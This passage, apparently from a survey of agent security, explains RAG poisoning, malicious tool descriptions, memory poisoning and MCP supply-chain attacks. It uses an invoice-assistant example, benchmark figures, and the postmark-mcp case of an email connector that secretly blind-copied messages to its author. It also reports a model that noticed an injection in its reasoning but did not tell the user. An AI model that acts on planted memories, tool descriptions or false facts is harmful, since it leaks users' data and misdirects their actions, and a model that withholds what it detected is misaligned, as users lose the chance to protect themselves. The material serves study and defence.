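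Chen and colleagues added 20 malicious examples to the driving agent's store of about 23,000, four to the question-answering agent's 10,000 passages, and two to the health-record agent's 700 examples. In 81.2% of tests with the trigger, all the retrieved examples were malicious. The harmful outcome, such as a collision, occurred in 62.6% of tests. The abstract's average attack success rate of above 80%, which Yang and colleagues repeat, matches only the retrieval result.

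Even 62.6% may overstate the attack's effect. With Llama 3 and one of the two types of encoder, the question-answering agent had the harmful outcome in 72.3% of tests. But all the retrieved examples were malicious in only 58.4% of tests, and in those tests the model produced the attacker's chosen action only 22.5% of the time, which is too rare to account for all the harmful outcomes. The same agent was right only 47.5% of the time without any attack, so some of the outcomes counted as attack successes were probably ordinary mistakes.

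The attack also requires more access than the black-box version of PoisonedRAG. The attacker must be able to write to the store, know the encoder and get the trigger into a query. Chen and colleagues showed that the attacker doesn't always need to know the exact encoder, because a phrase optimised for one encoder often worked on others, including a closed one from OpenAI. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, object to the assumption of write access, because an attacker who can only talk to an agent cannot write directly to its database. Their own attack gets content saved through conversation. They also point out that the attacker can hide the trigger in a web page or email that the agent processes. In the invoice example, a supplier's email could contain the phrase, so the clerk would not have to type it.

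### When the retrieved document describes a tool

An agent with access to thousands of tools cannot fit all their definitions in its context. The software can instead store the tool descriptions as documents, search them using the user's task as the query, and give the model only the top k to choose from. An attacker's tool description then has to meet the same two conditions as a handbook page, except that the attacker's "answer" is the name of a tool.

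*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on this process called ToolHijacker. The attacker publishes one malicious tool on an open platform to get agents to choose it for a certain task, such as checking the weather. The attacker cannot see the other tools, the users' requests, the encoder, the value of k or the model.

To get around this, the attacker builds a small imitation of the system with invented requests, invented competing tools, and a model of their own. A language model writes the opening of the tool description as a summary of what the invented requests have in common, which makes the description similar to real requests for the same task. For the rest of the description, a language model proposes variations, and the attacker tests how often the imitation system chooses the tool with each one. The best versions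 serve as the starting point for the next round. (Shi and colleagues also tested a version that optimises the wording token by token.)

The experiments used one library of 199 tools and another of 9,650, with seven tasks per library and 100 phrasings of each task. GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time in the small library and 85.1% of the time in the large one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it about 92% of the time in both. Without the attack, both models picked an appropriate tool at least 97% of the time.

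Zou et al. and Shi et al. each tested the two parts of their planted texts separately. The results below are for the Natural Questions collection with PaLM 2 and for one task in the small tool library with GPT-4o.

| Planted text | How often it was retrieved | How often the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, question only | 100% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, false passage only | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, both parts | 96% | 97% |
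| ToolHijacker, opening only | 100% | 5% |
| ToolHijacker, remainder only | 65% | 63% |
| ToolHijacker, both parts | 100% | 99% |

The pattern is almost the same for documents and tools. Text written only for the search reaches the model but has almost no effect on it, and the search often fails to retrieve text written only to influence the model. For PoisonedRAG, the middle column gives the share of planted texts retrieved, and an attack can succeed even when the search finds only some of the five planted for each question. On HotpotQA, however, the false passages already resembled the questions so closely that adding the question to them made no real difference.

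ToolHijacker therefore fits the definition of RAG poisoning, with the tool library as the document store, and it is also an attack through a tool definition. It succeeds only if the model selects the malicious tool, whereas the currency converter's description can do damage even if the model never calls the converter. Shi and colleagues did not run the tool after the model selected it, so their figures don't measure any harm that would follow.

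An attacker could combine the two approaches. If the invoice assistant retrieved its tool definitions, the converter's description would first have to rank among the top k for the clerk's request. Once the description was in the context, its instructions about the email tool could take effect even if the model chose another converter. Retrieval limits the exposure somewhat, since the description would be absent from tasks unrelated to currencies. But an attacker could write a description that resembles the company's most common requests.

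GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are now old models, but persuasive tool descriptions still often worked on much newer ones in the 2026 WebMCP test mentioned earlier. That test did not involve searching a tool library.

### False facts and many writers

A planted document doesn't need to contain any instructions. "The external auditor's address is..." is phrased as a statement of fact, and the assistant acts on it because it has been instructed to follow company policy. A tool description can also contain false statements, such as an exaggerated claim about what the tool does. But the Cursor demonstrations depended on instructions to read files or redirect emails, which look out of place to anyone who reads the description.

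Zou and colleagues compared false passages with planted instructions that told the model to give a particular answer to a question. On Natural Questions, the instructions succeeded 62% of the time and the false passages 97%. Much of that gap probably comes from the search, which returned 73% of the instructions but 96% of the false passages. On HotpotQA, where the search returned nearly all of both, the instructions succeeded 93% of the time and the false passages 99%. So once retrieved, the false passages were at least as effective as the instructions.

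To defend against prompt injection, developers can train a model to ignore commands in a document, but a model that ignored the facts in its documents would be useless for RAG. If the false address is the only one in the context, nothing there shows the model that the address is wrong. A well-trained model may therefore ignore a command to email the invoices but still send them after reading the false policy. Zou and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but the models they tested are too old to show how large the difference is today.

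The other difference is who can write to the store. A tool's definition normally has one supplier, and the company can record which version it approved. A handbook may have dozens of employees who are expected to edit it, so pinning it the way a client can pin a tool definition would raise an alert at every honest correction. An attacker might be one of those employees or might have stolen an employee's password.

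Many stores can also be written to by people whom nobody thinks of as contributors. If the company adds incoming email to the same index as the handbook, every supplier can add text that the assistant may retrieve. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue, describes such a route, in which the attacker places a document where a service connected to the agent's tools will take it in. The entry covers both false information and malicious instructions, and notes that an attacker may write the document to match common queries. Despite the word "tool" in the name, the poisoned item is the document that the tool finds, and the tool itself need not be malicious.

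Write access to a public source such as Wikipedia is easy to get but may not last. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. But in their experiments they added the poisoned texts directly to copies of the collections, so they didn't measure how many edits would survive until someone made a new copy.

### Defences in the search

One defence is to rephrase the user's question before searching, so that it no longer matches the question in the planted text. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 do this, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The effect is small because the encoder is designed to give similar embeddings to questions with the same meaning. Rephrasing also adds a language model call to every search. Deleting duplicate texts takes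 much less computation but had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently.

Another approach is to flag text with high perplexity, which means it is hard for a language model to predict. Random-looking strings have high perplexity, but planted texts written by a language model are fluent. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a threshold low enough to catch most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the legitimate ones. AgentPoison's triggers are also readable, and with a perplexity filter in place, the attack still reached its goal in 47% of the driving tests and 61% of the question-answering tests.

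Shi and colleagues had similar results with tool descriptions. They planted seven malicious descriptions in each library and tested a stricter filter, which measures perplexity over short stretches of text. When a language model wrote the descriptions, the filter caught one of the seven in the small library and none in the large one. In the large library, it also flagged 3% of the legitimate tools, or about 290 of 9,650. The filter did somewhat better against descriptions built token by token, whose wording is less natural, but still missed most of them.

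Retrieving more passages was a better defense in Zou and colleagues' tests. With k = 50, the five planted texts made up about a tenth of the retrieved passages, and the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 99% to 41%. But the model has to process ten times as many passages for every question, and the attacker can respond by planting more texts.

A larger k also makes the retrieval condition easier to meet. ToolHijacker's malicious tool ranked first for 89% of requests in one test, so k = 1 would have excluded it from the other 11%. With k above 3, the model always received the tool's description and chose the tool about 99% of the time. Adding legitimate alternatives helps when the model weighs several passages against one another, but much less when it must pick one tool and the attacker has written the description to win that choice.

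Another defence is to have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers, so that a single false passage can affect only one of them. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of defence would not stop AgentPoison, which often makes every retrieved example malicious. It also multiplies the number of model calls. It seems most useful for factual questions on which several independent documents agree, and less useful for questions about a company policy that appears on only one page.

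Training the answering model against prompt injection did little to protect tool selection. StruQ trains a model to take instructions only from a protected part of the prompt, and SecAlign trains it to prefer safe responses over ones that follow an injected command. ToolHijacker succeeded 99.7% of the time against the StruQ model in the small library and 96.7% against the SecAlign model. Shi and colleagues explain that the malicious descriptions contain no obvious instruction for the model to ignore. They read like descriptions of a suitable tool. *RevPRAG* (2024) proposes detecting poisoning from the model's internal activations instead of the text, but a company that uses a closed model through an API normally can't access them.

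Both attacks depend on being able to add documents or tools, but neither Zou and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested limits on who can add them. When a question is about where to send money, the invoice assistant could search only pages that a named employee has approved and leave out supplier emails. Somebody would then have to review each change, which might delay an urgent correction to the handbook.

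## How does memory poisoning work, and why can one write last?

An attacker can poison a document store by adding a document to it. Outsiders can rarely edit an agent's long-term memory directly, so in memory poisoning they usually get the agent to write the malicious entry for them. For example, a supplier could write in an email to a clerk's invoice assistant that the clerk wants a copy of every invoice sent to a certain address. If the assistant saves this as the clerk's preference, it may still be sending copies there next month, when the email is no longer in its context.

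*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example. An agent without long-term memory that obeys such an email may leak one invoice, while one that stores the false preference may leak all the later invoices too.

### Three steps to a later effect

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides memory poisoning into three steps. The attacker must get the agent to write to memory, control what it writes, and have the entry come back in a later session and change what the agent does.

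The attack on the invoice assistant could fail at any of these steps. The assistant might process the email without saving anything. It might save only that the supplier had asked about copies of invoices, which is true and harmless. Or it might save the false preference but never retrieve it, or retrieve it and ignore it.

The last step is similar to the two conditions for a planted handbook page, because a search may have to find the entry, and the entry then has to affect the model's output. The first two steps are new. A model often summarises or rephrases what it saves, so the attacker needs a message whose meaning stays the same when the model rewords it.

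An ordinary prompt injection works only while the malicious text is in the context. Memory poisoning needs one successful write, after which the agent itself loads the text back into the context. Dash and colleagues add that current systems have no robust way to track where a stored entry came from. Once the supplier's sentence is in memory, it looks like any other note about the clerk.

### Four ways into memory

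Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and what determines its content.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | Example in the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The request | An email says to remember that the clerk wants copies sent to the attacker's address |
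| Standing policy | Text that seems to fit a rule in the system prompt, such as saving relevant information | The model's judgement of what fits the rule | An email mentions, as a plain fact, that the external auditor receives copies at this address |
| Compaction | The context reaches its limit or the session ends | The model's summary of the session | Several attachments repeat the address, so the summary includes it |
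| Experience to procedure | The agent completes a task that looks reusable | The model's account of how it did the task | The assistant sends a copy while processing an invoice and saves the whole sequence as a skill |

Explicit instructions are meant to come from users, such as the clerk who wants totals in euros. An attacker can also supply them, because the model may mistake a request in an email for the clerk's own. In a variant of this attack, the agent acts on the planted text only after the user agrees. Dash and colleagues' examples include a document that instructs the agent to save a 90-day exemption from two-factor authentication if the user answers "yes", "ok" or "sure". The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question. The user says yes, and the agent stores the exemption.

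If an agent has a standing policy of saving useful information to memory, an attacker can poison that memory without giving a command. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a vague policy of this kind. Dash and colleagues give the example of a network administration document that states that re-entering credentials at a certain web address is standard procedure. An agent could save this as a useful fact about the company's network and later send an employee to the attacker's page.

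In compaction, the model shortens a long history by keeping what seems important. An attacker can trigger compaction while the malicious text is still in the context by sending an email long enough to fill the remaining space, and can make a claim look important by repeating it in different words. The instructions for writing the summary typically don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, so the supplier's claim and the clerk's request can end up side by side in the summary.

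HERMES, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can also turn a completed task into a skill and revise that skill with each use. If a planted step runs without an error, HERMES treats the step as validated, and later steps may come to depend on its output. Dash and colleagues infer from this design that a poisoned skill could become more entrenched with use, though they did not follow one through repeated revisions.

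### Loading memory and searching it

HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

If the invoice assistant worked like HERMES, the false preference would be in its context even when the clerk asked about something unrelated, and it would sit in the same prompt as the developers' instructions. If it worked like OpenClaw, the preference would enter the context only if the model ran a search and the search found the entry. But the benefit of loading everything is that the clerk gets her totals in euros even if the model would not have searched for her preferences.

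### How often a write succeeds and matters later

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark that measures the memory write and its later effect separately. It has 3,240 malicious test cases and 2,997 harmless ones. In each malicious case, the agent gets an ordinary task, such as handling an email or a file, with planted text in the task material. After the session, a language model judge checks whether the memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent gets a related request, and the judge checks whether the response follows the stored instruction.

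The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES with their default settings, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. In the table, "later effect" is measured only in cases where the write succeeded. The "both" columns show the product of the two rates, which estimates how often the whole attack worked.

| Attack | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: later effect | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: write | HERMES: later effect | HERMES: both |
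|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 37% |
| Command that waits for a "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59% |
| False fact without a command | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27% |
| Invented record of a past task | 31.67% | 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26% |
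| Malicious step in a new skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 43% |

For explicit commands on HERMES, the complete attack succeeds about 37% of the time (42.67% × 86.33%). Reporting only the second figure would more than double the apparent success rate. Reporting only the write rate can be just as misleading. OpenClaw stored the command that waits for a "yes" in more than two thirds of cases, but the complete attack worked in only about 9%.

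Dash and colleagues attribute HERMES's higher rates to its looser policy on what to save, its compaction threshold of only 2,200 characters, and its automatic loading of memory. The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in all of these ways at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes.

The results also come from a single model, and other models may save and use memories differently. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a labelled block and told it to treat the block as untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text itself and might get no such warning, which could make the attack easier. But the follow-up request was always related to the poisoned entry, whereas in a typical session with the invoice assistant, the false preference might not be relevant.

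### Why injection detectors miss false facts

Dash and colleagues also tested four existing prompt-injection detectors on the same kinds of text. The last two columns separate attacks with recognisable signs (commands or repetition) from attacks that read like ordinary content.

| Detector | Attacks detected | Harmless inputs flagged | Detected, with recognisable signs | Detected, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
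| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

PromptArmor, which examines the input with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, did best but still missed more than half of the attacks that had no recognisable signs. DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as malicious ones.

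Training on examples of memory poisoning did not solve the problem. PIGuard's detection rates for the two kinds of attack became almost equal, at 48.3% and 46.7%, but it still missed more than half of each and flagged more harmless inputs than before (5.3%). PromptArmor got slightly worse after the researchers adapted it.

Newer models might recognise more of the disguised commands. A false fact is harder to catch because nothing in the text shows that it is wrong, as with the planted handbook page. Dash and colleagues conclude that the system should check each proposed entry at the moment of writing, when it can compare the entry with what the agent is allowed to store and act on.

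### What happens to an entry after the write

MPBench covers one later session, while Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues followed planted text through sequences of up to 60 sessions, which they call trajectories. Their benchmark has 155 trajectories built from tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack. Of these, 93 take all their tasks from one domain, 31 mix the domains, and 31 use the same mixed tasks but start with a memory full of harmless conversations.

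In the main experiments, one tool result in the first session contained malicious text, and the agent then continued with ordinary tasks. The attacker's goal might be to make the agent transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a particular hotel. Because each session began with a fresh context, the text could affect later sessions only through memory.

They distinguish two ways the text can come back. In persistence, the agent retrieves the entry it wrote in the first session, while in propagation it retrieves a later entry that also contains the malicious content. Suppose the invoice assistant follows the false preference in March and then saves a note that it "sent the auditor a copy as usual". Retrieving the original preference in April would be persistence, and retrieving the March note would be propagation. The note also makes the false preference look like established practice.

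Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model. They tested a plain version of the malicious text and an optimised one, which a second model revised for each memory system using separate practice tasks. The table shows results for trajectories within one domain, with the plain version first.

| Memory system | What it stores | Later tasks in which it retrieved the malicious content | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal | Trajectories in which this happened at least once |
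|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and their relations | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
| Letta | A core that is always loaded, plus searchable archives | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to records of whole sessions | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

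Failure to save the text rarely stopped the attack. Every system except Mem0 stored the text in some form in more than 95% of trajectories. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts, stored the plain version in 61% and the optimised version in 77%.

The text that the system returned to the agent mattered more. In one case the researchers examined, Graphiti had kept the exact malicious text, but its search returned only short facts about relations, which omitted the instruction. Memora's search could instead find a harmless fact, follow a link to the session in which the agent had learned it, and return the malicious text from that session's record, so inspecting the facts alone would not reveal the problem.

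In Letta, the share of tasks affected is nearly as high as the share of trajectories affected, which suggests that an attack either failed or took over most of the later tasks. The attack also lasted longest in Letta. In the mixed-domain trajectories, Letta's agent still pursued the attacker's goal in around 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while the effect declined over time in the other four systems. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues link this to the core memory, which Letta supplies in every session.

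That result reversed when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. Letta retrieved the malicious content in 8% of later tasks, down from 56%, and the agent never carried out the attacker's goal. The existing memories may have influenced what Letta promoted to its core. Automatic loading makes an entry last only if the entry gets into the part of memory that is loaded.

A full memory also weakened the attack in the other systems but did not stop it. The agent pursued the attacker's goal in 1.5% to 5.3% of later tasks. Because each trajectory contains many tasks, 13% to 45% of trajectories still had at least one harmful session. One misdirected invoice a month could be a serious leak even if nearly all the assistant's work was normal.

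The damage may also come after the session in which the agent reads the malicious text. With A-MEM and the optimised text, the agent achieved the attacker's goal in 19% of first sessions but in 44% of later tasks. A company that investigated only the first session would often find nothing wrong.

The ranking of the systems is less certain than the general pattern. Each system used its own retrieval method and limits, so the experiment compares complete configurations. The ranking also depends on the model. When GPT-5.4 mini replaced GPT-5.6 Luna, the share of tasks affected by the optimised text fell from 46% to 5% with Letta, but rose from 30% to 49% with Memora.

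### False memories that wait for the right request

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, study what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which false memories have no effect until the user makes a suitable request. Their attacker controls only a document that the user gives to the assistant, and adds a reusable piece of text designed to make the assistant save any memory the attacker chooses.

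They tested 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. In 500, the memory was about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200, it was meant to change an agent's actions, for example by making it upload exported files to the attacker. When the model itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about the user and 91.5% of those meant to change an agent's actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

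In some assistants, a separate program called a memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to save. This usually made the attack harder. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5%, probably because the false memory had to get past two models. But the manager may run after the conversation, when it is too late to keep the malicious document out.

The attacker can also word the memory so that a later search will find it. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model propose rewordings of each memory m and scored them against n requests that the user might plausibly make:

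score(m) = (1/n) × [sim(m, q₁) + ... + sim(m, qₙ)].

Here q₁ to qₙ are the possible requests, and sim is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the memory and a request. A second model rejected rewordings that changed the meaning. This attacker increases the memory's similarity to a group of likely requests without knowing which one the user will make, whereas PoisonedRAG's attacker targets one known question.

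A vector search of stores holding 40 to 60 entries returned an action-related false memory among its top five results at least 98% of the time, even when the user's request had nothing to do with the attacker's goal. Requests to agents apparently resemble notes about how to do a job closely enough for the search to match them even when they are unrelated. When a language model selected the relevant memories instead, it chose a false memory less than 20% of the time on unrelated requests.

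Pulipaka and colleagues then measured whether agents acted on the action-related memories. When the request was related to the attacker's goal, the complete attack with GPT-5.5 worked in 65% of cases if a language model had selected the memories and in 62% if all memories were in the context. For unrelated requests, the rates were 2% with selection and 11% without it. Selecting memories therefore helped with unrelated requests, where the attack rarely worked anyway, but made little difference for related ones. If the clerk asks the assistant to process invoices, a good selection should include a preference about copying invoices.

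The abstract reports that poisoned memories led to the attacker's intended actions in 60 to 89% of evaluations. That range covers only related requests for which the memory was already in the context. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 60%, but the complete attack worked on it in only 3% of cases because the model rarely saved the memory.

The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three public assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the experiments, so these results confirm that real products were vulnerable but don't measure how often a typical attack would succeed.

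The assistants differed in what they told the user after a failed attack. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had control of its memory and saved nothing about the user's preferences or beliefs, it openly refused the planted request 42% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so in less than 1% of such cases. In one example, GPT-5.5 identified the injection in its reasoning but didn't mention it in its answer. The user would then have no reason to avoid the document and might give it to another assistant that does save the memory.

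### When the text arrives as the user's own

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary businesses were trying to plant entries in the memory of people's AI assistants, a practice it called AI recommendation poisoning. A company adds a "Summarize with AI" button to its website, and clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction, for example to remember the company as a trusted source.

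Over 60 days, Microsoft examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one was a security vendor. Some prompts contained complete advertising copy for the assistant to remember. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools. One was a ready-made package that website owners could install, which its promoters advertised as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

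These were attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many worked. It notes that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour it had seen earlier in Copilot, its own assistant. The findings are good evidence that companies use the technique, but they don't show how many people's assistants now give biased recommendations.

The experiments by Dash and colleagues and by Pulipaka and colleagues assume that attackers put text in outside content, and Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who can send messages as the user. The buttons don't fit this assumption, because a prefilled prompt enters through the user's own input field. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's requests from web page content could still save the entry, because the software presents the request as the user's.

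MINJA, an attack that Dong, Xu and colleagues published in 2025, needs no outside content either. The attacker only sends queries to the agent over several turns of conversation. Someone who poisons only their own assistant's memory does little harm to others, so this kind of attacker matters most when several people share one memory. If all the clerks shared one assistant and its memory, one of them could plant a preference that the assistant would later apply to a colleague's invoices. Dash and colleagues also leave shared memories out of their study.

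### Checking a memory before saving it

The simplest check is an instruction in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues added a short warning not to update memory based on outside content unless the user confirmed it. The warning had little effect on GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs.

They then used an automated search to find a better instruction, which was to save something only if the user asked for it in their own typed message. With this instruction, GPT-5.5's rate fell to 1.2%. When the researchers redesigned the attack with the defence in place, the rate rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi K2.6.

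Another defence combined the short warning with markers around the document and a reminder that its contents were untrusted. Against the redesigned attack, GPT-5.5 saved 2.6% of the false memories and Kimi K2.6 saved 3.0%, but GPT-5.4 saved 26.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro saved 56.4%. A company would have to test such a defence on the model it uses, and again after changing models.

To see whether the warnings made assistants less useful, the researchers tried 60 requests in which the user directly asked the assistant to save something. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 complied every time, with either the short warning or the optimised instruction. This suggests that an assistant would still save the euro preference, but the test covers only requests that the rule allows. If a supplier announces a new contact person by email, an assistant under the optimised rule should not remember the change until the clerk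 asks it to. The rule would also limit what the assistant can learn from compaction or from its own experience, a loss the test doesn't measure.

Dash and colleagues suggest a more specific policy on what the agent may store. For example, the invoice assistant could save how the clerk likes totals displayed, but look up payment details and email recipients in an approved list each time instead of saving them. They also propose checking stored entries before the agent acts on them, but they tested neither idea. OpenClaw's low rates are encouraging, but it also differs from HERMES in how it retrieves memories, and MPBench doesn't measure how much useful information either agent failed to save.

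Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues give a rough indication of this trade-off. After the trajectories that began with harmless conversations, they asked each agent a question about those conversations. A-MEM and Memora answered best, at 77% and 75%, but also had the highest shares of tasks affected by the attack. Letta, which the attack never affected in these trajectories, scored 65%. Graphiti reached 70% with few affected tasks, so a memory system can resist poisoning without being the most forgetful. The comparison covers only five systems and 31 conversation histories, so it can't establish how strict the trade-off is.

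### Source labels and deletion

A source label would record that the preference about invoice copies came from a supplier's email. The assistant could then use the entry as background but refuse to send anything on the basis of it. Dash and colleagues propose such labels, along with rules that give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or set them aside.

The label would have to be kept through every summary and revision. Suppose the assistant merges the clerk's preference for totals in euros with the supplier's false claim about copies. If the new entry keeps only the clerk's label, the assistant will trust the false claim as if it came from her. If it keeps only the supplier's label, the assistant may stop trusting her real preference. Storing the two statements separately avoids this but loses some of the compression that made the summary useful. The label also has to record more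 than who sent the message, because a prompt from one of the buttons that Microsoft found would otherwise be labeled as the user's.

Once a false entry is in the store, someone has to find and delete it. Microsoft advises people to check their assistant's saved memories, remove any they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. It also suggests that security teams search email and chat records for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". That search can show who may have received or clicked such a link, but not whether the assistant saved anything.

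Deleting the original entry may not be enough. With the optimised text in *MemoryDojo*, between 37% and 63% of the sessions that retrieved malicious content retrieved at least one later copy of it, depending on the memory system. If the clerk removed the false preference but left the notes about copies "sent as usual", the assistant could keep sending copies because of those notes. To find all such notes, the company would need a record of which entries came from which others.

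Clearing the whole memory removes the copies, but also everything useful the assistant has learned. The supplier's email stays in the inbox, so the assistant could read it again and save the same preference. An agent like HERMES loads a fixed copy of its memory when a session starts, so the company would also have to end any open sessions. Pulipaka and colleagues did not test deletion or review by users, and Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested no defences, so neither study shows how well a memory recovers after cleaning.

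## How do malicious tools and skills reach agents through the supply chain?

A supply-chain attack corrupts a component of the agent, such as the invoice assistant's email connector, whereas RAG and memory poisoning corrupt text that the agent reads while it works. The connector's outside developer can release a new version at any time, and the company runs that version with permission to send company email.

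### From publication to execution

A component normally goes through five stages, and an attacker can corrupt something different at each one.

| Stage | What normally happens | What an attacker can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A developer uploads the component to a registry | The publisher's apparent identity, for example by copying a known company's code and name |
| Discovery | A person or an agent looks for a suitable component | Names, descriptions, download counts and ratings |
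| Installation | Software copies the files and may run setup code | Setup scripts, the other packages that the component requires, and the written installation instructions |
| Update | The developer releases a new version | The code or text of a component that people already use |
| Execution | The component's code runs, or its text enters the model's context | What the code does, or what the model does after reading the text |

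Agents have a weakness at the discovery stage that ordinary software lacks, because language models sometimes name packages that don't exist. In their survey of run-time attacks, Yang and colleagues cite evidence that different models repeat the same invented names, so an attacker can predict a likely name and register a malicious package under it. An agent that tries to install the package then gets the attacker's code instead of an error message.

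Developers choose some of an agent's dependencies before release, but the agent may choose others during a task. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI travel agent that searches the web for hotels, finds a blog post about a corporate discount, and downloads the Python library it recommends. Nobody at the company decided to trust that library, and the same request on another day might lead the agent to a different one.

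The invoice assistant could have both kinds of dependency. Its developers chose the email connector when they built the assistant. If an invoice arrives in an unusual file format, the assistant might search for a package that can read it and install the one with the most suitable description. ToolHijacker showed that an attacker can write a description to get a tool selected in that kind of choice.

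### The route and the payload

"Supply-chain attack" describes how something malicious reaches the agent. "Tool poisoning", in its narrow sense, describes what reaches it (instructions in a tool definition) and how those instructions work (by changing the model's output). An attack can therefore be both, only one, or neither.

| What happens in the invoice assistant | Supply-chain attack? | Tool poisoning? | What sends the invoices |
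|---|---|---|---|
| The company installs a currency converter from a registry, and its description tells the model to email invoices to the attacker | Yes | Yes | The model's call to the email tool |
| The company installs an email connector with an honest description, and its code copies every message to the attacker | Yes | No | The connector's code |
| The clerk connects the assistant directly to the attacker's currency server, which supplies the malicious description | Only if the term covers connected servers | Yes | The model's call to the email tool |
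| The company uses an honest email connector, but a false handbook page tells the model to copy invoices to the attacker | No | No | The model's call to the email tool |

A third-party server is part of the agent's supply chain in the broad sense, because the agent depends on it. But when the agent connects to the server directly, there may be no package that the company could scan and no registry that could remove the server, so many supply-chain defences don't apply. Yang and colleagues use the term even more broadly and treat the documents an agent retrieves as a "data supply chain". By that definition, the false handbook page is also a supply-chain attack, and the term no longer distinguishes it from the malicious connector.

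The company needs to know both the route and the payload. Reading the tool descriptions could reveal the malicious converter, whether it came from a registry or directly from a server, but not the connector's hidden copying. Inspecting the connector's code would reveal the copying, but neither check would find the false handbook page.

Skills are harder to classify because one skill can contain instructions for the model, code for the computer, or both. The instructions are not a tool definition, so malicious ones fall outside the narrow meaning of tool poisoning, though they work in much the same way.

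### postmark-mcp: an honest description with malicious code

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software. Postmark offers an MCP server that lets agents send email, and the server's code is public on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer copied this code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the company had not published its server on npm.

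ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, dates the package's upload to 15 September and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. The security company Koi, which discovered the attack, reports that the 15 earlier versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's address.

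This is the email connector attack from the invoice example. According to Koi, nothing else changed in that version, so a client that compared hashes of the tool definitions would have found no difference.

Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm. On 26 September, OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The deletion prevented new installations but did not remove existing copies. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

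Neither Koi nor Postmark reports a confirmed victim. Koi counted about 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Paubox, an email company, reports 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. One user can download a package several times, automated systems also download packages, and some of these downloads may have been harmless versions.

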